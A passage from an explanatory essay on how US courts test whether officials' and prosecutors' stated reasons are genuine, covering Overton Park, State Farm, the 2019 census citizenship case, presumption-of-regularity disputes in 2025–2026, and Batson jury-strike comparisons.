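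By then the trial court was holding more than half a million dollars, the difference between what the market agencies had charged since 1933 and what Wallace's order allowed. Wallace reopened the proceeding to decide who should get the money, and in 1939 he set rates for those years at the same level as before. The government asked the trial court to distribute the money according to those rates, and the market agencies objected. Over the government's protest, the court allowed the agencies' lawyers to question Wallace in person at the trial. They asked him at length how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. They stressed that he had disregarded a memorandum in which one of his own officials had urged points in the agencies' favour.

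The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new rates in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), its fourth ruling in the dispute. Justice Felix Frankfurter added that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that setting rates on evidence resembles a judge's work. He argued that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, so courts should protect the administrative process equally. He wrote that cabinet officers who decide cases are not assumed to be "flabby creatures, any more than judges are".

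If agency heads are to be treated like judges, they have a good claim to a judge's protection only when they also follow a judge's procedures. Hughes had used the comparison against Wallace in 1938, when he observed that an appeals court would readily overturn a trial judge who privately adopted one side's proposed findings. Wallace's own staff had been one of the sides in the case before him.

Justice Owen Roberts dissented in 1941, using evidence that didn't depend on Wallace's testimony. Conditions at the stockyards had changed after 1933, yet Wallace's new cost findings matched the old ones "even to the fourth decimal place", with one immaterial exception. Roberts concluded that Wallace had not really considered the changes. Frankfurter replied that Wallace had noted them, including the growing share of animals that arrived by truck, but had given them less weight than the market agencies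 wanted. The matching figures are probably better evidence than anything Wallace could have said about his open-mindedness, but they are equally consistent with a closed mind and a sincere conclusion that the old rates were right.

### A highway without findings

Unlike Wallace, who had signed 180 findings, the official in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) had given none. Federal law barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. If none existed, the project still had to include all possible planning to reduce the harm. In November 1969 Secretary John Volpe gave final approval to a six-lane section of Interstate 40 through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 acres and separate the zoo from the rest of the park. Volpe did not explain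 why other routes were unsuitable or why design changes could not reduce the damage.

Residents and conservation groups sued, arguing that the road could go around the park or through a tunnel, and that the Secretary had relied on the Memphis City Council instead of deciding for himself. They wanted to question Bridwell, a former Federal Highway Administrator who had told a Senate subcommittee about a meeting with the council. The government produced affidavits, sworn written statements prepared for the lawsuit, indicating that the Secretary had made the decision and that it was justified. The lower courts accepted the affidavits and refused to let the challengers question Bridwell, because they believed they could not probe an official's mental processes. The government could therefore give its own account of how the Secretary decided, while the challengers could respond only with their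 own affidavits.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected this. The affidavits were post hoc reasons of the kind *Chenery* excludes, and the trial court had to review the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. Because the record alone might not show which factors the Secretary had considered, Marshall explained when a court could ask for more. If officials made findings at the time of the decision, challengers need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they can question the officials. If there are no such findings, the officials' testimony may be the only way to review the decision effectively. The court could also let the Secretary write findings after the fact, but it would have to read them critically.

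Officials who want to avoid testifying therefore have a good reason to write down their grounds when they decide. But writing them down protects officials even if the grounds are false. If the official wrote "rule 4" to hide his suspicion about the woman's address, her lawyer would still need strong evidence of bad faith before questioning him about it, and questioning him would often be the best way to get that evidence.

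Justice Hugo Black wanted to send the case straight back to the Secretary, because he saw no sign that the Secretary had "raised even a finger" to obey the statute. Marshall thought review in the trial court would be faster, but that court sent the decision back to the Secretary in 1972 anyway. In January 1973 Volpe refused to approve the park route he had approved three years earlier. Tennessee never built the road through Overton Park, and Interstate 40 now passes north of the park.

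Volpe may have reversed his decision because of the Court's strict reading of the statute, rather than because he had to explain himself. Marshall wrote that the Secretary could not approve the destruction of parkland unless the alternatives presented unique problems.

### One sentence about a bank

Two years later, the justices considered the case of an official who had given a reason, but a very short one. In 1967 a group of applicants asked the Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, for permission to open one in Hartsville, South Carolina. He refused in a letter saying that the factors in support of a new bank "are not favorable". When they asked him to reconsider, he sent an examiner to the town a second time and refused again. This time he explained that he could not find a need for the bank, and he listed five local institutions that together held about $40 million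 in deposits.

An appeals court found these explanations too unclear to review and ordered a trial at which both sides would present evidence afresh. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). It held that a court should review the record "already in existence" rather than build a new one. The trial court could obtain further explanation from the agency if it needed one. But the Comptroller had given his reason at the time, though curtly, and the court had to judge his decision by that reason. If the record did not support his finding that Hartsville had enough banks, the court had to send the application back to him.

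The heating letter would probably count as a curt explanation of this kind. A court would then ask whether the woman's file supported a finding that she was not ordinarily resident. Her five months away might be enough, and the court would have no reason to consider what the official thought of her building.

### Reading the record for airbags

A court can still learn a good deal from a record, as the dispute over *passive restraints* showed. These devices, such as airbags and automatic seatbelts, protect people in a crash without any action on their part. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to fit one or the other in all new cars by the 1984 model year. Its road-safety agency expected airbags in 60 per cent of cars and automatic belts in the rest, and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

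In 1981 the agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. It explained that manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and that owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently. The agency could no longer predict that many more people would wear belts, and it thought the likely benefits too uncertain to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

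To assess this explanation, a court can first check the data. The manufacturers' plans were in the record, and they supported the agency's view that drivers would get few of the benefits of airbags. The court can then consider what else the agency could have done, such as requiring airbags or belts that owners couldn't detach. Finally, it can check whether the facts support the agency's choice. If detachable belts are unlikely to save many lives, that is a reason to stop manufacturers from relying on them, but it doesn't follow that the agency should let manufacturers fit no passive restraint at all.

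The D.C. Circuit found gaps of this kind. It held that the agency had too little evidence for its doubts about belt use, had not adequately considered belts that stay attached, and had not considered an airbag requirement at all. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983), the justices agreed that the agency had failed to justify the cancellation. Justice Byron White wrote that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He listed four faults that would normally make a regulation arbitrary:

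- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence it had.
- Its explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

A court can check for all four without asking anyone what they were thinking, but the actual reason for the decision may stay hidden. Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter as president in January 1981, and the agency reopened the rule the following month. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, thought the agency's new view seemed related to the election, and he considered that a legitimate reason to reassess the rule. The majority did not need to decide whether he was right about the cause, because the agency's explanation was inadequate either way.

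The ruling also affected what manufacturers had to build. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a standard that required passive restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986.

### Why not simply ask?

Frankfurter justified the bar on questioning officials by comparing them with judges and by calling courts and agencies "collaborative instrumentalities of justice" that should respect each other's independence. Respect for an agency's independence is a reason to hesitate before calling a cabinet secretary to the stand, but a much weaker reason to excuse a junior official who handles benefit claims. It is also odd to treat a few hours of questions as a greater intrusion than cancelling the agency's decision, which courts do regularly.

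Another defence is that officials need to speak candidly to one another before they decide. The official who sent Wallace an awkward memorandum was giving useful advice, and the market agencies' lawyers then used it against Wallace. If staff expect this, some will stop writing such memoranda. The *deliberative process privilege* protects documents for the same reason. It lets an agency withhold drafts, advice and recommendations that its staff produced before a decision, although it does not normally cover plain facts and a judge can sometimes override it. The concern is reasonable, though none of these cases shows how much candour the protection preserves. It is a weak reason to protect Bridwell, who had already discussed the Memphis meeting in front of senators.

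Many decisions also have no single author. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that the Memphis highway had been more than a decade in the making. A federal roads bureau approved the park route in 1956, the Federal Highway Administrator approved it in 1966, and Volpe's predecessor endorsed it in 1968. Volpe's testimony could have explained only the last step. One witness's account would therefore be incomplete, but it could still be worth hearing. The challengers also had a narrower question that Bridwell might have been able to answer, which was whether the Secretary had made up his own mind.

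A benefits official who decides hundreds of claims a year could not testify about each one and would remember few of them. Courts therefore need some way to limit the questioning of officials. Requiring evidence of bad faith does this, but it favours officials who hide their motives well.

The remaining argument for the bar is that officials may not know their own reasons, a point on which its defenders agree with the legal realists. Hutcheson wrote that a judge loses sight of how he reached a decision once he has made it. Wallace's testimony illustrates the problem. When asked whether the 1933 order was his independent conclusion, he replied that it "very definitely" was, "as based on the findings" of the Bureau's men. He then tried to be more accurate and called it his "own independent reactions" to those findings. He was a cooperative witness, but it is hard to tell from his answer who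 had set the rates.

The realists' point also applies to the written findings that courts read instead of hearing officials testify. An official who can't identify his reasons when he testifies may not have known them when he signed the order. If so, a court has good reason to examine whether the evidence supports the decision, as White did, but it can't assume that the written reason produced the decision.

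Some questions also require less self-knowledge than others. Wallace could not say clearly what had persuaded him, but he could easily say what he had read, whom he had met and who had drafted the findings. Frankfurter's ruling nevertheless covers questions about how, and how thoroughly, an official studied the record. The 1936 rule requires the person who decides to consider the evidence, but it is difficult to enforce because a challenger usually can't ask whether he did. A Nevada referee who signed a model's draft without reading the hearing transcript would have the same protection in a court that followed Frankfurter.

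### Who assembles the record?

Under the *presumption of regularity*, courts also assume that officials acted properly and for the reasons they gave. Anyone who claims otherwise must produce evidence. A ruling printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1971) called the presumption "a particularly strong one" and an additional burden on people who challenge an agency. Marshall accepted that it applied to Volpe's decision but wrote that it did not protect the decision from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review".

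Some presumption of this kind is unavoidable, because agencies can't prove in every lawsuit that each official read each file. The difficulty comes from combining it with the bar on questioning. The woman needs strong evidence of bad faith before her lawyer can question the official, but the county holds most of that evidence. Until she obtains it, the court will assume that the official was honest.

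The county would also compile the record that the court reviews. Suppose a supervisor had emailed the official about fraudulent claims from her building. The county might omit the email because someone was careless or thought it irrelevant, or withhold it as privileged advice. The judge would then see a file that was only about five months' absence, and the refusal would look more regular than it was.

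Courts can correct an incomplete record, as one later did for humanities grants that the government had cancelled. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Train* (Environmental Law Reporter), an appeals court allowed limited discovery, the compulsory disclosure of evidence, so that the challengers could check whether the agency had withheld documents that belonged in the record. Gavoor (2018) would confine courts to *completing* a record by adding material that the agency had before it and left out, and regards *supplementing* it with other documents as improper. His distinction would let the woman add the supervisor's email but not a new report on how the county treats carers. She would still need some reason to suspect that the email existed.

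A longer record isn't necessarily more revealing. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes records and reasons as procedural substitutes for checking whether an agency was right, which let judges review decisions without having the agency's expertise. He also describes how much work they require. The federal government's latest revision of its limit on fine-particle pollution took three years to change one number. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to a regulation for which the statute requires only a "concise general statement".

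Caputo nevertheless wants to extend the record when an agency uses AI. His proposed "Model and System Dossier" would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. In the heating case, the ordinary file might contain only the application, the label "not ordinarily resident" and the letter. A dossier could also contain the test in which a new address lowered the probability from 0.62 to 0.41, if the county had run that test and kept the result.

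## The census citizenship question: a reason the Supreme Court found contrived

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would include a citizenship question for every household. He wrote that the Department of Justice had requested the question because it wanted better data on citizens of voting age to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a 1965 law that protects minority voters. Ross had the authority to decide, and he gave his reason in writing when he announced the decision, which is all that *Chenery* requires of an agency head. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices sent the decision back to him anyway because they did not believe the reason.

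The census had not asked every household about citizenship since 1950. Later censuses asked only a sample, and the Census Bureau, which is part of Ross's department, resisted asking everyone because it feared that noncitizens would not reply and the count would be less accurate. The count determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives and affects how much federal money each state receives.

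### How Ross obtained his reason

Ross began working towards a citizenship question about a week after he took office in early 2017. No document from that time connects the idea with the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request from anyone.

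Commerce staff also suggested that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division might want the data for voting-rights cases. The division showed no interest until Ross contacted the Attorney General himself. In December 2017 the Justice Department sent a formal request, which drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. The Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, and the Justice Department declined. Three months later Ross presented the request as the reason for his decision.

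### How the documents came out

States, cities and immigrant organisations sued. In June 2018 the government gave the trial court an administrative record that included the Justice Department's letter. Soon afterwards, at that department's urging, Ross added a memo with "further background", which disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The memo gave the challengers a reason for suspicion, which the woman in the heating case would not have, and they argued that the record must be incomplete. The judge agreed, and the government accepted the addition of more than 12,000 pages, including the emails about the search for a willing agency.

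The judge also allowed the challengers to question officials under oath. The Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross but let the rest go ahead. The official who had written the Justice Department's letter then agreed that the citizenship question "is not necessary for DOJ's VRA enforcement efforts". He also admitted he did not know whether the new data would be more precise than the data his department already had.

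Chief Justice John Roberts held that the judge had allowed the questioning before the challengers had made the strong showing of bad faith that *Overton Park* requires. At that stage they were entitled only to a complete record. But he thought the 12,000 pages that arrived later largely justified the questioning. A later challenger would therefore do best to show first that documents are missing, then use them to argue for questioning.

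The opinion is less clear about how much those documents must prove. Roberts wrote that no particular step in Ross's process stood out as improper, and he relied on several points "considered together". Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that the majority never identified which new material amounted to a strong showing of bad faith. The complaint is fair, because the opinion gives little help to a trial judge with a weaker set of emails.

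### A reasonable choice with a contrived reason

Roberts was the only justice who agreed with both halves of the ruling. He and four conservative colleagues held that the evidence supported Ross's choice. The Census Bureau had recommended relying on existing government records, which would have required it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Asking the question as well would reduce that number to 13.8 million, but about 9.5 million answers would conflict with the records. The Bureau could not measure which set of errors was worse. It predicted that the question would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent, but it could not rule out other causes for the pattern behind that prediction. Roberts concluded that Ross was entitled to choose between the two imperfect methods.

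Roberts, joined by the four liberal justices, then held that Ross's explanation did not match what had happened. Ross had given only one reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, and Roberts wrote that it "seems to have been contrived". He quoted a 1977 appeals court opinion that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

These holdings are compatible because a court can check whether the facts support a choice, as in the airbag case, without knowing whether the official cared about those facts.

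The Court never established why Ross wanted the question. The trial judge had found that his reasons were unknown but had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act, and that the challengers had not proved a discriminatory motive. Unlike an employee who alleges pretext, the challengers had to show only that the stated reason was false and did not have to identify the real one.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four liberals, also thought the stated reason was weak on its merits. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act fifteen years after the census last asked every household about citizenship, so the government had always enforced it with data from samples. Nobody had given Breyer an example of enforcement that suffered as a result. The reason could still have been sincere, but its weakness makes the emails more damaging.

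### Should an adequate reason end the inquiry?

Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. The Administrative Procedure Act lists six standards for setting an action aside, and none requires courts to look for pretext. He thought pretext could matter, at most, if the record proved that the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. He read the emails as evidence that Ross had several reasons. The approach to Homeland Security, for example, might show that officials thought the data would help with immigration and national security.

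Thomas also stressed that Ross had listened to the Census Bureau. Ross at first favoured using the question alone, then decided to combine it with government records. But both options included the question, so the change shows only that he was flexible about what to add to it.

The best evidence against Thomas's view is that the policy director tried to find out whether Ross could go ahead without any request. This resembles the test of resubmitting the heating claim with a new address, because it shows that Ross's staff were still trying to add the question without the voting-rights reason. Ross may have come to believe in that reason once he had it, which would make it a sincere afterthought, like the argument Hutcheson found for his patent ruling. The documents don't rule that out, and Thomas would have used the presumption of regularity to give Ross the benefit of the doubt.

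Thomas feared that opponents of almost any major policy could collect similar evidence. He cited the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 decision to regulate internet providers more strictly. A dissenting commissioner had said that the agency changed course only because "President Obama told us to do so." Justice Samuel Alito thought the Administrative Procedure Act gave courts no authority to review the census question. He warned that any of about 1,000 district judges might now order the questioning of cabinet officers.

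### Eidelson on political responsibility

Benjamin Eidelson's *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* justifies the ruling differently, arguing that Roberts was protecting the public's ability to hold an administration responsible for its choices. Courts had mainly used this kind of review to catch blunders, illegality and political interference with experts. Eidelson, who had represented some of the challengers in the DACA case, finds the newer purpose in both the DACA and census rulings. Together, the two rulings count against three kinds of explanation.

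A post hoc explanation gives new reasons after the decision, as Kirstjen Nielsen did when she added policy reasons after Elaine Duke had ended DACA. If the government can change its reasons during a lawsuit, the public can't respond to the real ones in time. In a buck-passing explanation, officials claim that they had no choice. Duke did this when she relied on the view that DACA was illegal, which invited people to blame the law for a decision that the administration could have defended as its own policy. A pretextual explanation, like Ross's, leaves voters arguing about the wrong thing. Ross arguably passed the buck too, since he said he was responding to another department's request.

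Eidelson argues that an administration may make an unpopular choice but must accept the political consequences. This explains why Roberts could approve Ross's choice and still reject his reason. It also fits Roberts's remark that agencies must give reasons that both courts and "the interested public" can scrutinise.

Roberts accepted the usual reply that mixed motives are normal in government. He wrote that politics, public relations and interest groups routinely influence decisions without appearing in the official explanation. A court can't reject a stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones. This limits how much the ruling can improve political accountability. An official who states a genuine but minor reason and conceals the decisive one may mislead voters almost as badly as Ross did, but the decision would still survive judicial review.

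The law professor Kathryn Watts, whose work Eidelson discusses, would let agencies rely openly on political considerations. Officials would then have less need to invent technical reasons, but would still have an incentive to hide a motive that might lose votes.

The limit matters in the heating case too. If the official distrusts the woman's building but also thinks five months is too long to be away, the letter gives one of his real reasons. The census ruling would then not help her, even if he would have granted the same claim from another address.

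### What the finding achieved

Roberts did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful, so Ross could have made a new decision for a better reason, as the SEC did in 1945. But SCOTUSblog noted on 27 June 2019, the day of the ruling, that the government had repeatedly told the justices it had to finalise the questionnaire by the end of that month. The 2020 census went ahead without the question. The remand would probably have achieved much less if Ross had had another year.

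WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports that government experts had predicted the question would cause the census to miss about 6.5 million people. Roberts held that Ross could reasonably accept that risk, so the ruling did not rest on it.

Other challengers will seldom have such good evidence. Roberts wrote that it is rare for a court to review so extensive a record, "and it should be". The government had volunteered the memo that exposed the gap, accepted the extra pages into the record and conceded in the trial court that a pretextual reason would justify a remand. Ross had also relied on a single reason. A more careful official could give several, at least one of them true, and leave fewer emails as evidence. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Doremus* (2021), a federal judge in Washington quoted the line about naiveté but found that the challengers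 had not overcome the presumption of regularity.

### Distrust of the government in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration has given judges many more occasions to consider the presumption. *When Government Gets it Right* (July 2025), a Harvard Law School paper, described outright rejections of the presumption as rare and the grounds for them as poorly defined. Some judges were already second-guessing the government's explanations without mentioning the presumption.

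*The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) is a running count by the legal website Just Security. By 20 November 2025 it listed more than 60 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations, up from more than 35 in mid-September. It also listed 68 findings of arbitrary conduct, which are weaker evidence of distrust because a judge can find a decision arbitrary without doubting anyone's honesty. The lists are also a selection from a very large number of disputes. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration's policies had prompted more than 700 lawsuits by May 2026.

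Courts have differed in how much they doubt the administration. In *New York v. McMahon* (February 2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts relied on the census ruling's line about naiveté when allowing challengers to seek evidence outside the record. In *Doe v. Edlow* (July 2026), an Ohio court wrote that the administration's actions had "called into question" whether it had forfeited the presumption of regularity. *Trump's lawyers won't stop lying in court*, from Public Notice, a newsletter hostile to the administration, cites *Federal Education Association v. Trump*, a dispute over union protections in which the court listed earlier cases where judges had refused to apply the presumption. Litigants have also used the census precedent to challenge reasons that ChatGPT wrote for cancelling humanities grants.

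Some courts have gone further and identified an unlawful motive. Just Security cites the cases over Trump's orders against law firms and his administration's campaign against Harvard University, in which judges found that the government was retaliating. If officials punish someone for protected speech, that motive can itself make the action unlawful, so a court has to decide what the actual reason was. Roberts avoided doing that in the census case.

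The White House answers that the lower courts are often at fault. Higher courts had sided with the administration in nearly half of the 31 cases in an Associated Press review published by Fortune. Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, said higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would keep complying with lawful ones. The reversals are a reason to be cautious about counts of lower-court rulings, but a government can win an appeal without the higher court deciding that its stated reason was honest.

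The administration's lawyers argued for the presumption before the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. By law, a president can remove a governor only "for cause", and he accused her of making false statements on mortgage agreements before she joined. Solicitor General John Sauer told the justices that courts had consistently presumed the regularity of presidents' actions and declined to examine their subjective motives.

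On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts repeated the line about naiveté and warned that, under a weak standard, any past misstep could become "a ready pretext" for removing a governor. Kavanaugh, who had joined Thomas's dissent in 2019, was in the majority. Thomas dissented again, arguing that courts must presume a president's stated reasons are valid.

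Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* treats the ruling for Cook as permission to examine a president's motives. It also describes a narrower reading, in which Roberts required a serious cause and a careful check that one exists, but did not approve any inquiry into motive. The narrower reading is safer, because the Court ruled for Cook on the basis that Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond, and did not decide whether the mortgage accusation was a pretext.

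Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor — for now* reported that Trump called the ruling "strictly procedural" and signalled that he would try again. If he gives Cook a hearing and then dismisses her on the same grounds, the courts may have to decide whether they can ask if the mortgages were his real reason.

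## Jury selection: testing a stated reason by comparing similar cases

The challengers in the census case had thousands of pages of emails, but a defendant who suspects a prosecutor of removing jurors because of their race usually has only what everyone in the courtroom has just seen and heard. Since 1986, American trial judges have had to decide in that setting whether a prosecutor's stated reason for removing a juror is the real one. Often the best evidence is how the prosecutor treated the other potential jurors.

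Before a trial, the judge or the lawyers question a panel of potential jurors. The judge dismisses those who cannot be fair. Each side can then use a fixed number of *peremptory strikes* to remove others, traditionally without explanation. In the trial that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a Black man was accused of burglary, and the prosecutor used four of his six strikes to remove all four Black people on the panel. The trial judge said the lawyers could "strike anybody they want to", and an all-white jury convicted the defendant.

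Under a 1965 precedent, a defendant had to show that prosecutors excluded Black jurors in case after case, which was nearly impossible where courts kept no record of jurors' race. *Batson* let defendants rely on what happened at their own trial, and it set out three steps:

1. The defendant points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck jurors because of their race, such as a pattern of strikes.
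2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for each strike.
3. The judge decides whether the defendant has proved purposeful discrimination.

Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a prosecutor could not satisfy the second step by simply denying a racial motive or by assuming that Black jurors would favour a Black defendant. The reason had to relate to "the particular case to be tried".

### A reason that need not be plausible

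At a robbery trial in Missouri, a prosecutor struck juror 22, a Black man, because he had long, unkempt hair, a moustache and a goatee. The prosecutor said the facial hair looked "suspicious". A state appeals court accepted this as a legitimate "hunch", the word Hutcheson had used for his own decisions. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the prosecutor had not plausibly explained how a man's hair would affect his work as a juror.

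The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Purkett v. Elem* (1995). The justices held that the explanation given at the second step need not be "persuasive, or even plausible", as long as it is race-neutral. The judge decides whether to believe it only at the third step, where a far-fetched reason will probably fail.

This makes some sense, because the defendant has to prove discrimination and a silly reason can be sincere. A prosecutor may really distrust men with beards. If a foolish reason ended the inquiry, defendants would win without proving anything about the prosecutor's motive.

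Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the ruling abandoned *Batson*'s requirement that the reason relate to the case. A prosecutor could now satisfy the second step by saying that a juror's surname began with S. Stevens also said that the Missouri trial judge had never assessed the prosecutor's explanation, because the judge thought the defendant had failed at the first step. The majority nevertheless treated the state courts as having found that race had not motivated the strike. If Stevens was right about the record, no state court had seriously considered whether the hair was the real reason.

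*Purkett* leaves almost all the work to the third step, and the judge needs some way to do it without reading the prosecutor's mind.

### Comparing the jurors

The *comparator test* checks whether a decision-maker treated other cases the same way when the stated reason applied to them too. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black juror for being divorced, the judge can check whether the prosecutor also struck divorced white jurors. If he kept them, divorce alone can't explain the strike.

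The best-known use of the test is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). According to an extract of the opinion published by Oxford University Press, the 108-person panel for Thomas Miller-El's murder trial in Dallas included 20 Black people. Nine were excused for cause or by agreement, prosecutors struck ten, and one served.

One of the ten was Joe Warren. The prosecutor said he struck Warren for thinking that execution was an easy way out and that defendants should suffer more. But he accepted several jurors who were not Black and had expressed the same view. He explained that he had struck Warren early, when he had plenty of strikes left, and had used them more sparingly later. This explanation was reasonable and could be checked against the record, which showed that he had accepted a white woman with similar views before he reached Warren, when he had at least as many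 strikes left.

Another Black panel member, Billy Jean Fields, firmly supported the death penalty. The prosecutors said that he would not vote for death if a murderer could be rehabilitated. This misdescribed his testimony, and they had accepted others with comparable views. They also cited his brother's criminal convictions but had not asked Fields about them, though one would expect them to ask if the convictions worried them.

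A federal appeals court tried to justify the strike of Warren by suggesting that he was generally ambivalent about the death penalty. The justices rejected this because the prosecutor had never said so, and judges applying *Batson* are not supposed to think up a rational basis for a strike. The result resembles *Chenery*, but the justification is different because *Chenery* protects an agency's authority to make its own choices. In jury selection, judges must determine what motivated the prosecutor, and a reason that first occurred to an appeals judge is very poor evidence of that.

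The test assumes that jurors' answers reflect their own views rather than the way the prosecutor questioned them. In Dallas, prosecutors used a graphic description of an execution when questioning 53 per cent of the Black panel members but only 6 per cent of the white ones, and gave the rest a bland account. A graphic description is more likely to make someone hesitate about the death penalty, and that hesitation gives the prosecutor a neutral reason for a strike. A judge who compared only the answers would miss this, so the justices compared the questions too.

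### Eleven reasons and a list of names

No two jurors are the same, so the result of a comparison depends on how similar they have to be. In *People v. Hardy* (2018), the California Supreme Court required them to be materially similar in the respects that mattered to the prosecutor's stated reason. That test is workable when the prosecutor gives one reason. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), reproduced by FindLaw, a Georgia prosecutor gave eleven reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett, a Black woman, and eight for striking Eddie Hood, a Black man. It would be hard to find a white juror who matched either of them on every point.

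Justice Clarence Thomas argued in his *Miller-El* dissent that a comparison between two jurors is fair only if all the stated reasons apply to both. He had a point, since a lawyer can accept one drawback in a juror but not four. But his approach would reward prosecutors for giving long lists of reasons. In *Foster*, Chief Justice John Roberts instead checked the reasons one at a time.

| Reason for striking a Black juror | White jurors whom the prosecutor accepted |
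|---|---|
| Garrett was divorced. | Three of the four who were divorced |
| Garrett, at 34, was too young. | Eight who were under 36 |
| Garrett said she did not know the victim's neighbourhood, though she had gone to school nearby. | A woman who gave much the same answer and lived within half a mile of the murder |
| Hood had a son of about the defendant's age. | A man with a 17-year-old son, who said the defendant's age would probably affect his sentence |
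| Hood's wife worked at a hospital that treated mentally ill people. | A woman who had worked at the same hospital |

Any one of these rows could have an innocent explanation, but it is much harder to find one for all of them. The prosecutor's main reason for striking Hood also changed. He first said the "only thing" that concerned him was Hood's son, and later said the "bottom line" was Hood's church.

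Foster also had evidence that defendants rarely see: the prosecution's file, which he obtained under Georgia's public-records law years after his 1987 trial. Someone had highlighted the names of the Black panel members in green. A list headed "definite NO's" had six names, and the first five were those of the five Black people who had qualified to serve. Garrett was on that list, although the prosecutor had told the trial court that she was "questionable" and that he decided to strike her at the last minute.

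The state replied that *Batson* had been decided only months before the trial, and that its lawyers had kept notes on race to defend themselves against accusations. Roberts rejected this explanation partly because nobody had offered it in almost thirty years. He also conceded that it was unknown who had written some of the notes.

Much of the evidence in the table was already in the questionnaires and transcripts in 1987, but the Georgia courts still accepted the prosecutor's reasons. The comparator test can expose an inconsistency, but a judge who finds the prosecutor believable may explain it away.

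### Counting strikes and questions

Counting strikes across many jurors can help when individual comparisons are disputed. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row* recounts that district attorney Doug Evans tried Curtis Flowers, a Black man, six times for the same crime, and across those trials struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he could have struck.

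In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction from the sixth trial by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also noted in his opinion that the prosecution at that trial asked the five Black people it struck a total of 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and the eleven white people who served a total of 12, about one each. A lawyer who asks one person many more questions than another will learn more to object to about that person.

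The two counts don't prove the motive for any particular strike, but they make coincidence a poor explanation. Few defendants can present numbers like these, because few are prosecuted six times by the same person.

Evans was also the prosecutor in *Pitchford v. Cain*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 28 May 2026. He had struck four of the five Black potential jurors at Terry Pitchford's murder trial. He said that one had returned late to court, two had brothers convicted of violent offences, and the fourth was, like Pitchford, a young, unmarried father. The trial judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on. When the defence raised the subject again, the judge said its objections were already in the record.

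Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, held that the trial judge had skipped the third step, and that Mississippi's highest court had unreasonably blamed the defence for not arguing it. After *Purkett*, a judge who stops at the second step has established only that the prosecutor gave a reason other than race. Kavanaugh added that comparison with similar white jurors is "often the only way" to prove discrimination at the third step.

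Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the four dissenters, thought Pitchford's lawyers had failed to make that comparison in time. The lawyers had based their argument on the number of Black jurors, and one of them later said she had not challenged the reasons as pretexts. The dispute was mostly about how far federal courts should defer to state courts. Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case* notes that the ruling did not decide whether Evans had discriminated and did not automatically give Pitchford a new trial.

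### Why so few objections succeed

*Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), by Elisabeth Semel and colleagues at Berkeley's law school, examined nearly 700 decisions by California's intermediate appeals courts from 2006 to 2018. The courts found a *Batson* violation in fewer than 3 per cent of them. The figure leaves out objections that succeeded at trial, because defendants who win there have no reason to appeal the point. Appeals courts also defer to the trial judge, who saw the prosecutor give the explanation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many strikes were discriminatory, but it does show that a defendant who loses the argument at trial has little chance of winning it on appeal.

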